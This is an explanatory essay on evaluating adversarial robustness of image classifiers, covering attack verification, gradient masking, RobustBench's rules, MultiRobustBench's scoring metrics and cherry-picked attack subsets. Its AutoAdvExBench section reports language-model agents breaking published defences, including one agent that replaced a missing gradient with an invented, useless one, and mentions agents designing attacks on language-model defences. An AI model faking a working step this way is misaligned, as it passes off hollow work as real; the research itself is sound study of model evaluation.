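Checking an attack is fortunately much easier than finding one. In their corrected version, Zhang and colleagues had one program save the final adversarial images to disk. A separate program then loaded those images and tested them against the original defence and data. A leaderboard could require the same from anyone who submits an attack. The organisers would need the altered images, not just a reported accuracy, and their own program would confirm that:

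- no colour value differs from the original by more than ε or leaves the valid range;
- the images correspond to the right test images and labels;
- the published model, with no parts removed or replaced, misclassifies them.

This takes one pass through the test set for a deterministic model, but a randomised model needs repeated runs and an agreed rule for counting images it misclassifies in only some runs.

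### Did RobustBench's rules work?

RobustBench does not accept randomised models, so this defence could not have entered its ranking. The case supports that rule in one respect, because the rule kept a model whose score was tens of points too high from appearing in third place.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's results also show why randomness makes scores hard to compare. For a smaller network trained from scratch, they list an accuracy under attack of 64.06%, but 44.53% in the same row for the last attack in the sequence. The higher figure is apparently the accuracy when the network is run again on the attacked images with new noise, while the lower one counts an image as lost once any attack has succeeded. Both measures are reasonable, but a ranking has to use the same one for every model.

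Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) give a more extreme example in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an existing classifier and trained only the new part, with a small learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The combined model had no rounding or other step that obviously blocks gradients. Yet it lost only a few points of accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, while an attack that worked around the gradient masking succeeded almost every time.

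Black-box attacks such as Square were partly effective against a single model of this kind. Boytsov and colleagues combined three such models and picked one at random for each query, which largely defeated the black-box attacks as well. On CIFAR-10, with classifiers that had already been adversarially trained, the combination scored 90.8% under AutoAttack, 17 points above RobustBench's leading entry. Under an adaptive attack, it scored 18.2%.

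They built this model to expose a weakness in the test, not to propose a defence. They warn that a researcher can easily make the same mistake by accident, and say it happened to them. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints a warning that is easy to miss and suggests its version for randomised models. That version contains only gradient-based attacks, which masking defeats.

The rule keeps a model out of the ranking, but the model's designers can still run AutoAttack themselves and compare the result with the leaderboard, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan did. The model then gains prestige from the comparison but has no entry where readers could find a corrected figure. An unranked list of excluded models, with the strongest known attack on each, would help.

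RobustBench's rule against randomised models also seems to have excluded this defence partly by luck. On CIFAR-10, getting around CrossMax lowered accuracy by 21 points, and the first round of averaging over randomness lowered it by only 5 more. The split would probably differ if the steps came in another order, and the final step included more averaging. CrossMax is not random, so if the designers had fixed the noise in advance, their model would apparently have met all of RobustBench's conditions with the main source of masking still in place. Boytsov and colleagues' single models are also deterministic and have gradients that look usable. There are good reasons to exclude randomised models, but the remaining models still need to be tested with adaptive attacks.

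### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Adaptive attacks depend on volunteers, who have been scarce. Zhang and colleagues used only known techniques, and they say that breaking a defence today is mainly a matter of applying such techniques rigorously. That work may suit AI agents (language models that can read files and write and run code), which could ease the shortage.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well agents do this. They started with 612,495 research papers, used automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe defences, and narrowed these by hand to 211 suitable ones with public code. They could not get most of that code to run after a few hours of effort. The final collection has 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which use similar ideas but have short, clean code written for teaching.

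For each defence, the agent gets the code, 1,000 images and a limit on the size of the changes, and it has to return 1,000 altered images. It may use any method. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. The agent has four tasks, which follow the way a human expert would proceed:

1. Run the defence on an image and get its class scores.
2. Make the whole calculation differentiable, so that it yields a gradient.
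3. Try a one-step attack to check that the gradient is useful.
4. Extend this to a many-step attack such as PGD.

The first results, from March 2025, showed a large gap between the two sets of defences. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added a newer model and a combination of several agents in a later version of the paper. The figures are the percentage of defences broken.

| Agent | Teaching code (24 defences) | Research code (51 defences) |
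|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Several agents combined | 87 | 37 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the teaching code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. A test using only tidy examples would have missed most of this difference.

Much of the difficulty had little to do with robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run, obtained gradients for 22, made the one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. No model in the first study broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. RobustBench would spare an agent most of this trouble because its models load through a common interface and already have gradients.

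The remaining failures are more worrying for a leaderboard. Carlini and colleagues found that the agent never correctly identified a fix when a defence gave misleading gradients. In one case, it replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the image's pixel values, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. Such agents could automate routine work, but they would probably have missed what was wrong with CrossMax.

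Some of the defences in the benchmark already had published attacks, which a model could have seen in training, although giving the agent the attack paper did not help it much. A perfect score may also be impossible, because some defences work. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, has about 87% accuracy on unaltered images and 44% under the best known attack, so it would narrowly count as unbroken.

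Nobody appears to have published AutoAdvExBench scores for models released in 2026, but evidence from related problems suggests that they would do considerably better than earlier models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed new attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* found that coding assistants could read the code of a language-model defence and design attacks around its assumptions. In November 2026, Anthropic said that its automated testing system, Anvil, had outperformed human testers on several tasks, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. This evidence is indirect because none of it concerns image classifiers.

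Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. The agents in the first AutoAdvExBench study cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. At those rates, one attempt on each of the 98 defences in RobustBench's main table would have cost about $50 to $370.

An agent's results would fit best in the "best known" column, next to the fixed AutoAttack score. Any adversarial images that pass the organisers' checks are valid, however the agent found them. A failure to find any is much harder to interpret, because the agent may have hit a software error before it attacked anything. Carlini's website *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* addresses this by publishing the agents' logs for each defence. Readers could use similar logs on a leaderboard to see whether an unbroken model had withstood a competent attack or the agent had never got its code to run.

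## MultiRobustBench: scoring a defence against 180 attacks

RobustBench keeps a separate table for each threat model, and a defence near the top of one table may do badly in another. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) combines many threat models into a single score. It tests 16 defences on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. It ranks the defences by average performance over the attacks and again by performance under the worst attack, and no defence is in the top three of both rankings.

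### Nine types of attack

An attack in this benchmark is one type of change at one strength, such as an ℓ2 change of up to 0.5. It corresponds to a threat model, whereas the four attacks in AutoAttack are different ways of searching within one threat model. For each type, the strength rises in 20 equal steps to the maximum in the table. The types have different units, so their maxima are not comparable.

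| Type | What the attacker changes | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Colour values, with a limit on the sum of the changes | 30 |
| ℓ2 | Colour values, with a limit on the straight-line size of the change | 2.5 |
| ℓ∞ | Colour values, with a limit on the largest single change | 0.1 |
| ℓ1 JPEG | The frequency values that a JPEG file stores instead of pixels, with a limit on the sum of the changes | 20 |
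| ℓ∞ JPEG | The same frequency values, with a limit on the largest single change | 0.2 |
| StAdv | The positions of pixels, each of which can shift by its own small distance | 0.1 |
| Elastic | The positions of pixels, with smoothed shifts that warp the image | 1 |
| ReColor | Colours, through a function that turns each colour into a slightly different one | 0.1 |
| LPIPS | Anything, with a limit on how different the image looks according to a trained network | 0.5 |

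For the three pixel norms, Dai and colleagues ran only APGD-T and FAB-T from AutoAttack to save time. For LPIPS, they ran two attacks and counted the model as failing on an image if either succeeded. They used a binary search to find the smallest change that made the model fail, rather than testing every image at all 20 strengths.

MultiRobustBench uses the same admission rules as RobustBench. It leaves out Square Attack, so it has no gradient-free check on the norm attacks and no basis for a warning like RobustBench's reliability flag. A deterministic model that masks its gradients could therefore score too high.

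### Attacks the developer knew about

Developers of a defence usually prepare for some attacks and then face others. Dai and colleagues write K for the set of attacks in the test and K_learner for the set the developer used. The developer had full knowledge if the two sets are the same, partial knowledge if they partly overlap, and no knowledge if they have nothing in common. For example, a developer who prepares for invisible changes has no knowledge if the attacker instead covers part of the image with a visible patch.

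None of the 16 defences was trained on all nine attack types. Six used standard forms of adversarial training on ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes, and five were trained on a mixture of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. Three used variation regularisation, which penalises a model for giving very different class scores to two altered versions of the same image. Another was trained on LPIPS changes, and the last used only random changes.

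A column in the ranking gives the percentage of attacks seen in training, counting unaltered images as a 181st attack. For a defence trained on ℓ2 changes up to 0.5, training covers the four ℓ2 strengths from 0.125 to 0.5 plus unaltered images, so the figure is 5/181, or 2.76%. The figure is 8.84% for a defence trained on all three pixel norms, and 11.60% for one trained only on LPIPS changes, because its training budget covered all 20 LPIPS strengths.

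The column therefore measures how many strengths a developer covered, but is a poor measure of how many types. It also omits attacks used only to choose between models, although Dai and colleagues' definition of K_learner includes them. The published percentages match the training attacks alone, so a developer who used scores on all 180 attacks to choose between models trained on ℓ2 changes would still have 2.76% in the column.

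### The competitiveness ratio

Some attacks are harder to withstand than others. If the best achievable accuracy under one attack is 30%, a model that reaches 27% has done well, but a plain average of accuracies would count this as a poor result. The competitiveness ratio (CR) corrects for this by dividing a defence's accuracy under each attack by that of a reference model trained on that very attack. For a defence h, an attack P and a reference accuracy acc*(P), the two versions are:

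average CR = 100 × mean over all P of [acc(h, P) / acc*(P)]

worst-case CR = 100 × minimum over all P of [acc(h, P) / acc*(P)]

Both run over the 180 attacks and the unaltered images. Here is an invented example with only three conditions:

| Condition | Reference accuracy (%) | Defence accuracy (%) | Ratio × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95 | 90 | 94.7 |
| ℓ2 attack | 75 | 60 | 80.0 |
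| Elastic attack | 50 | 5 | 10.0 |

The average CR is 61.6 and the worst-case CR is 10.0. The plain average accuracy is 51.7%.

The references are the same for every defence, so the average CR is a weighted mean of accuracies, with weights proportional to 1/acc*(P). One point of accuracy counts three times as much under an attack where the reference accuracy is 30% as under one where it is 90%. The correction gives hard attacks more weight, and any error in a reference accuracy changes the weights.

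### Two rankings

The top three entries in each ranking were:

| Ranking | Defence | CR | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacks seen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | Noise generation, three norms, extra data | 67.76 | 88.87 | 8.84 |
| Average, 2nd | Data augmentation, ℓ2, synthetic images | 65.44 | 91.79 | 2.76 |
| Average, 3rd | Noise generation, three norms | 63.54 | 81.45 | 8.84 |
| Worst case, 1st | Variation regularisation, LPIPS | 3.30 | 72.47 | 11.60 |
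| Worst case, 2nd | Perceptual adversarial training, LPIPS | 3.04 | 71.58 | 11.60 |
| Worst case, 3rd | Manifold regularisation | 2.47 | 72.14 | 0.55 |

The top three defences in the worst-case ranking are fourth to sixth in the average ranking, and they have the lowest clean accuracies of all 16 defences. Manifold regularisation, which came third in the worst-case ranking, used only random changes and never trained on an adversarial example.

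Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks to see what affects the scores. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. A million synthetic images raised the average score with every training method. They left the worst-case score roughly unchanged for networks trained on LPIPS or ℓ∞ changes, lowered it for ℓ2, and raised it only for networks trained on all three norms. Smaller networks generally did better than larger ones on both scores, although RobustBench's best models tend to be very large.

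One of these networks had an average CR of 69.14, which Dai and colleagues describe as better than anything on the leaderboard. But they used weaker norm attacks in these experiments, and they say elsewhere in the paper that the scores are not directly comparable.

### Worse than random guessing

Dai and colleagues say that every defence does worse than random guessing in the worst case. A CR of 3.30 means that the leading defence's accuracy was 3.3% of the reference's accuracy under the same attack. That is at most 3.3%, since the reference cannot exceed 100%, and about 2% if the reference scored 60%. Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10%. A model can score below that because an attacker can steer it away from the right answer, which is impossible with a random guess. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, later cited the result as "3.3% robustness", which makes the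 ratio look like an accuracy.

A high worst-case score means little without the clean accuracy next to it. A program that answered "cat" for every picture would be right 10% of the time under every attack. Its lowest ratio would be on unaltered images, where a reference scores about 95%, so its worst-case CR would be about 10.5, three times the leader's. The admission rule about non-zero gradients would exclude this program, but Dai and colleagues saw a similar effect in networks during training. The worst-case score dropped sharply in the early epochs, which they attribute to an untrained network essentially guessing and becoming more vulnerable to the worst attack as it learns.

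Scores this low also make the order unreliable. If the top two defences had the same worst attack, the gap between 3.30 and 3.04 is at most 26 images out of 10,000. Dai and colleagues tried another formula, which divides the defence's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy, even if the two come from different attacks. The same three defences ranked highest, but in reverse order.

The worst-case CR is still lenient in assuming that the attacker uses the same attack on every image. A stricter measure, union accuracy, counts an image as lost if any attack in the set succeeds on it. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested one model against twelve attacks. Its lowest accuracy under any single attack was 26.57%, but its union accuracy was 8.36%.

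The 2023 paper doesn't use union accuracy because if no model can do better than guessing under one of the attacks, every model's union accuracy will be low, however well it does against the others. Dividing by a reference avoids this, but the score is then no longer the share of images that are still classified correctly under attack.

### The stability constant

A defence trained on ℓ2 changes up to 0.50 should not collapse at 0.51. The stability constant (SC) is meant to detect such collapses, and lower values are better. Its calculation has four steps:

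1. Set the difficulty of each attack equal to the error rate of the reference model trained on it.
2. Pair each attack in the defence's training with every attack in the test whose difficulty is within three percentage points.
3. For each pair, divide the difference in the defence's accuracy by the difference in difficulty.
4. Take the largest result.

Suppose a defence scores 70% under an attack it trained on and 45% under another, and the two attacks have difficulties of 30.0% and 32.5%. The result for that pair is 25/2.5, or 10.

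The published constants are far larger, up to 5,823 for perceptual adversarial training. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so a constant that large requires two attacks whose difficulties differ by less than 0.02 points, which is fewer than two test images in 10,000. Differences that small are probably noise from training the references, so the constant depends heavily on which attacks happen to be almost tied in difficulty.

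The constant also depends on what the defence trained on, which determines the pairs. A defence trained on LPIPS changes has 21 starting points, while manifold regularisation starts only from unaltered images. The constant is the largest result over all pairs, so it is usually higher when there are more of them. Manifold regularisation's constant of 1.75 therefore does not show that it is thousands of times more stable. With a window of one point instead of three, its constant would have been zero, because hardly any attack is within one point of no attack in difficulty.

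Comparing defences trained on the same threat model is fairer, because they share the same pairs. Among the four ℓ∞ defences, the constant ranges from 1,801 for variation regularisation to 2,309.5 for Mądry and colleagues' method. The advice on MultiRobustBench's website is to compare the constant only within such groups, although the ranking lists it for all defences in one column.

### Hidden weights in the average

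The reference accuracy in the formula is meant to be the best any model could achieve. In practice, Dai and colleagues used the mean accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks, a small standard design, because larger networks take longer to train. A strong defence can therefore have a ratio above 100, which they consider useful because it shows gains from better architectures. But it also lets a high ratio under one attack make up for a failure under another. If the reference at 8/255 did as well as Mądry and colleagues' network on RobustBench (44.04%), RobustBench's leader (73.71%) would have a ratio of 167, enough to offset a ratio of 33 under another attack.

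MultiRobustBench also kept each reference network from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. Choosing by test results makes the references look slightly too good and every defence slightly too weak by comparison. This probably has little effect on the ranking, unless the bias is much larger for some attacks than for others.

The range of strengths matters more. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or 0.031, so six of the 20 ℓ∞ strengths are within it and 14 are above it. A defence with a ratio of 100 up to 0.03 and 20 beyond that would have an ℓ∞ average of (6 × 100 + 14 × 20)/20 = 44. If the range stopped at 0.06, with ten strengths up to 0.03 and ten above it, the same defence would average 60.

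The choice of attack types has a similar effect. Five of the nine types, and so 100 of the 180 attacks, limit a norm in pixel or JPEG space. Robustness to one of these often carries over to the others. In Dai and colleagues' 2025 tests, a CIFAR-10 model trained only on ℓ2 changes had 70% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack and 64% under a JPEG attack, but 0.8% under StAdv. Counting related attacks separately favours defences that specialise in them. A defence with a ratio of 90 on the five norm types and 30 on the other four averages 63.3, which ranks it above a defence with 60 on all nine. If norms, position shifts, colour changes and LPIPS each counted for a quarter, the first defence would average 45 and rank below the second.

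The worst-case score does not depend on the number of related attacks, but one extreme attack can decide it. According to Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues' slides for *MultiRobustBench*, attacks that shift pixels generally dominate these scores.

For an earlier metric, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) chose attack strengths more carefully. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, they warned that too many or too few strengths in one range can make an attack look artificially strong or weak. They chose six strengths per attack so that reference accuracies fell in a similar pattern for every type. The score for one attack type, UAR, is 100 times the sum of the defence's six accuracies divided by the sum of the six reference accuracies. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean UAR over six attack types.

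UAR divides one sum by another, while the average CR is a mean of separate ratios. The difference can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example with one weak and one strong version of an attack:

| Model | Accuracy, weak attack (%) | Accuracy, strong attack (%) | UAR | Average CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 90 | 75 |
| Model B | 64 | 20 | 84 | 90 |

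UAR weights a point of accuracy equally at every attack strength, so model A's lead under the weak attack decides the result. The average CR gives more weight to the strong attack. Dai and colleagues argue that mUAR is still biased by differences in difficulty between attack types, but this seems wrong, since each UAR already divides by the reference accuracies for its type. The two metrics differ instead in how they weight strengths within a type.

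Kang and colleagues also asked developers not to train on their six test attacks. They trained networks on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, altered by ℓ∞ changes of increasing size. When the training budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, UAR against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but mUAR fell from 42.3 to 37.5. A leaderboard with only ℓ∞ attacks would have shown only the improvement, which is why it is worth testing on unfamiliar attacks too.

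### The dispute over averages

Criticism of averaging over attacks predates MultiRobustBench. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, was presented at a leading security conference in 2019. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) objected that it reported averages over attacks when security requires a worst-case analysis. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC had highlighted a defence called NAT for its "average security", although earlier attacks had shown that NAT was less robust than Mądry and colleagues' method.

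Carlini objected both to averaging over attacks within the same threat model and to averaging over different threat models. In the first case, if nine weak attacks fail on every image and a tenth always succeeds, the average is 90% but the true robust accuracy is zero. In the second case, Carlini explained that a DEEPSEC robustness of 60% would describe an attacker who picks ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time and ℓ0 (a limit on how many values change) 5% of the time. This attacker then picks an attack of that type at random and fails 60% of the time, but no real attacker would choose attacks this way.

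DEEPSEC's developers defended their approach in the discussion thread *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019), arguing that practical security is often relative. They noted that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, though neither is secure against every attack. They added that Mądry and colleagues' model is robust only within its norm limit, which is not the worst case either. Carlini agreed that robustness comes in degrees but insisted on measuring it by worst-case accuracy.

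Carlini is right that averaging over search methods is a mistake, and MultiRobustBench avoids it. When it runs two attacks of the same type, a defence gets credit for an image only if it classifies the image correctly under both.

Averages over threat models are harder to judge. MultiRobustBench's average assumes an attacker who picks among 180 attacks at random. Dividing by the reference accuracies makes the results more comparable but does not make that attacker more realistic. Carlini's complaint about large changes also applies in part. DEEPSEC used ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, three and six times the usual budget, and MultiRobustBench's range also extends to 0.1.

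The worst-case ranking addresses the objection directly, but with every score at 3.30 or below, it hardly distinguishes between defences. The average ranking can still show progress while the worst case remains unsolved. It would also be the right measure for someone who knew how often each attack occurs, if the weights matched those frequencies. Users with other needs can recalculate the scores on the website for attacks they choose, without changing the official ranking.

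### Developments since 2023

Dai and colleagues said they would add new defences and attacks. In December 2025 the website still described the same nine attack types and two CIFAR-10 rankings. It had gained a column for compute, and the heading "Extra data" had become "Extra Real Data", which makes clear that synthetic images do not count.

The official leaderboard has added at least one defence to the original 16. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with four leaderboard entries, including E-AT, a fine-tuning method that is not in the 2023 paper. The new method beat the listed entry's average CR on one of four network designs and used less computation on three. Its best score was 61.87, about six points below the 2023 leader.

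In a 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues, some of whom also created MultiRobustBench, argue that a single model is unlikely to withstand every present and future type of attack. They propose that researchers also study how quickly a deployed model can recover from a new attack, which they call resilience. A resilient defence has to stay robust to old attacks, offer some protection against a new one from the start, and regain full robustness within a set time, without losing much clean accuracy.

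Dai and colleagues tested a version of this in the 2025 paper. They took a CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ2 changes and trained it further on StAdv. Its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack fell from 69.70% to 45.45%. When they added a penalty for attacks moving the class scores far from their original values, accuracy fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%. A ranking computed once would not show such losses, because they appear only after an update.

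For these experiments they reported average and union accuracy instead of the competitiveness ratio, and again the method that did better depended on the measure. A model trained on four attacks one after another, with the penalty, had an average accuracy of 58.85% and a union accuracy of 34.92% after 27 hours of training. A model trained from scratch on the strongest of the four attacks for each image took 61 hours and had a lower average accuracy (54.18%) but a higher union accuracy (37.44%).

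## Letting users choose the attacks while the ranking stays fixed

MultiRobustBench lets users choose which attack types count towards the scores they see. Someone who worries only about shifted pixels can select StAdv and elastic attacks, and the website recalculates the competitiveness ratio (a defence's accuracy divided by a reference model's) for those two types. The official ranks stay the same whatever the user selects.

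Dai and colleagues let users choose the attacks because some defences aim to withstand only certain ones, such as the three pixel norms, and an average over nine types is a poor test of those defences. They keep the ranks fixed because the leaderboard is supposed to reflect performance across a diverse set of attacks that people would not notice.

Selecting attacks changes their weights in the average score. The official average weights every attack equally. A user's selection sets the weights of the excluded attacks to zero and keeps the rest equal.

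### Attacks that users can view but that never count

The website also offers results for nine further types of attack, which have no effect on the ranking.

| Type | What the attacker controls | Why it does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Affine warp | Six numbers that shift, rotate, scale and shear the whole image | Much easier to withstand than StAdv |
| Perspective warp | Eight numbers that allow a wider range of distortions | Much easier to withstand than StAdv |
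| Hue, saturation, brightness, contrast (four types) | One number each, applied to the whole image | Much weaker than ReColor |
| Snow, fog, Gabor (three types) | Patterns laid over the image | Not aimed at CIFAR-10 |

The warps and colour changes are weak mainly because the attacker has so few numbers to adjust. An affine warp has six, while StAdv has 2,048 because it can move each of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels separately. Fewer numbers do not always mean a smaller change, since a rotation can move a corner pixel much further than StAdv would.

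Leaving out weak attacks makes sense for the average. A defence with an average ratio of 60 on the nine ranked types and 100 on nine weak ones would have a combined average of 80, and the gaps between defences would shrink. Leaving them out makes less sense for the worst-case ranking, which uses each defence's minimum. An attack that every defence withstands well never sets that minimum, so including it would change nothing. If including an attack did change a defence's score, the attack was not weak for that defence.

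### A worked example

Suppose a leaderboard has three defences and four attack types. The invented figures below show each defence's accuracy as a percentage of the reference accuracy. The example ignores unaltered images and differences in attack strength.

| Defence | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | Elastic | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 10 | 25 | 58.75 | 10 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 35 | 57.5 | 35 |
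| C | 30 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

C leads on average and B leads in the worst case. Four attack types can be combined in 15 ways, not counting the empty selection. A, B and C each have the same ratio for ℓ∞ as for ℓ2, so the 15 selections reduce to 11 rows:

| Selection | Number of subsets | Average of A | Average of B | Average of C | Leader on average | Leader in worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
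| One norm | 2 | 100 | 65 | 30 | A | A |
| Both norms | 1 | 100 | 65 | 30 | A | A |
| StAdv | 1 | 10 | 65 | 90 | C | C |
| Elastic | 1 | 25 | 35 | 90 | C | C |
| StAdv and elastic | 1 | 17.5 | 50 | 90 | C | C |
| One norm and StAdv | 2 | 55 | 65 | 60 | B | B |
| One norm and elastic | 2 | 62.5 | 50 | 60 | A | B |
| Both norms and StAdv | 1 | 70 | 65 | 50 | A | B |
| Both norms and elastic | 1 | 75 | 55 | 50 | A | B |
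| One norm, StAdv and elastic | 2 | 45 | 55 | 70 | C | B |
| All four | 1 | 58.75 | 57.5 | 60 | C | B |

Each defence ranks first in some subsets of the attacks, whether the ranking uses the average or the worst case. On average, A leads in seven subsets, C in six and B in two. In the worst case, B leads in nine, and A and C lead in three each.

C would also lose its official lead if the weights changed slightly. Equal weights give the two norms 50% of the average. If that share rose to 51%, with the rest split evenly between StAdv and elastic attacks, A would overtake C.

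Under the fixed-ranking rule, a user who selected ℓ∞ and ℓ2 would see C in first place with a score of 30, A in second with 100, and B in third with 65. Each number is correct, but a reader who didn't know the rule would think the table was wrong.

The nine ranked types on MultiRobustBench give 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possible selections.

### What removing attacks does to a score

Removing attacks can never lower a worst-case score. Let T be the full set of attacks, S any non-empty part of it, and r(P) a defence's ratio under attack P. The minimum over T is no greater than r(P) for any P in T. Every attack in S is also in T, so the minimum over T is no greater than any ratio in S, including the smallest. Therefore

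min over S of r(P) ≥ min over T of r(P)

An average can move either way. If n attacks have a mean ratio of m, and someone removes one with ratio r, the new mean is

m′ = (n·m − r)/(n − 1) = m + (m − r)/(n − 1)

Removing an attack raises the mean if its ratio was below average and lowers the mean if it was above. A's average rises from 58.75 to 75 without StAdv and falls to 45 without ℓ∞.

When developers quote a worst-case score for a subset of attacks they picked themselves, it is only an upper limit on the official score, because it can match or exceed that score but never fall below it. For example, A's worst-case score is 10 officially but 100 on the two norms.

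A defence can have a high average on a subset of attack types and a much lower one on the full set. If it averages 90 on three of nine types, its overall average could be as low as 30, because it could score zero, the lowest possible ratio, on the other six.

A higher score does not always mean a higher rank, because rivals' scores change too. If model A's developers dropped only StAdv, A's worst-case score would rise from 10 to 25, but A would still be last, behind B at 35 and C at 30. They would have to drop elastic attacks as well for A to come first.

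A developer can easily find the subset of attacks that makes a defence look best. For any number of attacks k, the k attacks with the highest ratios give both the best average and the best worst case. Because the accuracies already exist, the developer can also try all 511 selections in a fraction of a second to find those where the defence beats its rivals.

### How often a favourable subset exists

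Other areas of machine learning have the same problem with datasets and tasks. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen forecasting methods on thirteen datasets and searched for the selections of a given size that made each method look best. With four datasets, about what most studies in the field use, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. Even with six, 77% could reach the top three.

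Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, recalculated the results of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark with eight language tasks, using four tasks at a time. The 70 possible sets of four produced only six different winners. Dehghani and colleagues also compared ten of the model designs on various selections of tasks, and three never reached the top five. The choice of tasks can therefore put a good model in first place, but it rarely moves a poor one near the top.

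Selection can also reverse a comparison between two methods. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) shows this with two standard algorithms on 66 datasets. Gradient-boosted trees do better on average than logistic regression, but someone who chooses which results to report can lead readers to the opposite conclusion.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a public collection of datasets, points out that outsiders have essentially no way to know whether researchers chose a subset of datasets before or after seeing the results. To illustrate the problem, it presents a deliberately empty idea that looked very good on twenty chosen datasets.

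These studies examined datasets, not attacks, so their percentages may not carry over. But defences tend to work best against the attacks used in their training, which gives their developers many favourable subsets to choose from.

### The case for and against a fixed ranking

The best argument for a fixed ranking is that developers can't choose which attacks determine it. If the ranks changed with the selected attacks, the developers of A, B and C could all truthfully report first place on the same leaderboard.

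A fixed average over many attacks also rewards defences that work against a wide range of them. Dehghani and colleagues list the leading model for 26 selections of tasks from Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs. BigBird, the overall winner, leads in nine selections, more than any other model, but it doesn't lead on any single task. A defence with a similar record might be the sensible choice against an attacker whose methods nobody can predict.

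Dehghani and colleagues themselves see this preference for all-rounders as a drawback, because a model that is excellent at the one thing a user needs can still have a low average. For example, in Dai and colleagues' results, the best defence against elastic attacks, with an average ratio of 38.48, was seventh in the average ranking, and the best against StAdv, with 50.35, was sixth. A user who faced only one of these attacks and picked from the top three would have missed the best defence.

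Some evidence suggests that a benchmark close to the user's problem is a better guide than a broad average. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) studies models that rely on misleading shortcuts in their training data. For each of eight datasets, it compared the method that did best on the most similar benchmark with methods chosen by averaging over benchmarks. The most similar benchmark gave the best choice for five of the eight. Eight datasets are too few to be conclusive, but the result supports letting users narrow the attack set.

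User selection is also useful for research. Longer training lowered the full worst-case score of networks trained on LPIPS changes. By looking at each attack type separately, Dai and colleagues found that elastic attacks accounted for the drop and that longer training generally helped against the other types, which could not be seen from the full score alone.

Even a fixed ranking depends on which attacks the organisers chose. They picked nine types from an unlimited number of possible attacks, and a different choice could have produced a different leader. But they made that choice once for everyone, and developers who submit later can't change it.

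Keeping the ranking fixed only prevents people from calling their own ranking the official one. The website recalculates every defence's score for the attacks a user selects, so anyone can already sort those scores and publish the resulting order. Letting the site rank defences for each user's selection would therefore remove little protection, provided that readers could not confuse that ranking with the official one.

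### Four possible remedies

The simplest fix for the confusing display is to show two columns, "official rank" and "rank for your selection". With ℓ∞ and ℓ2 selected, A would be second in the official column and first in the other. The official column should stay visible whatever the user selects, so that screenshots include both ranks.

Any table, chart or link that a user exports could automatically record the selected attack types and strengths, whether the results are average or worst case, the date, and the official rank. The date matters because new defences and attacks can change the result. Readers could then see which attacks were selected, but not whether the developer had tried many other selections first.

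The organisers could define a few named subsets in advance, such as "pixel norms" and "pixel shifts", and ask that papers quote only results on those. A developer would then have perhaps five selections to choose from instead of 511. In the example, A leads on norms and C on shifts, and B can no longer claim first place on average by pairing ℓ∞ with StAdv. Users with an unusual combination of threats would have no matching subset, but they could still select attacks freely for private use.

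*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) gives a method for choosing subsets of datasets that preserve the full ranking, with confidence intervals, and finds that small subsets are often enough. This would help organisers who want a smaller test. Subsets for users with narrow threats have a different purpose, and a subset that always reproduced the official ranking would be useless to those users.

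A leaderboard could also report how often each defence comes first across all possible subsets of attacks. In the example, A leads in 47% of subsets, C in 40% and B in 13%. A developer who quoted one favourable subset would then have to explain why the defence led in so few of the others.

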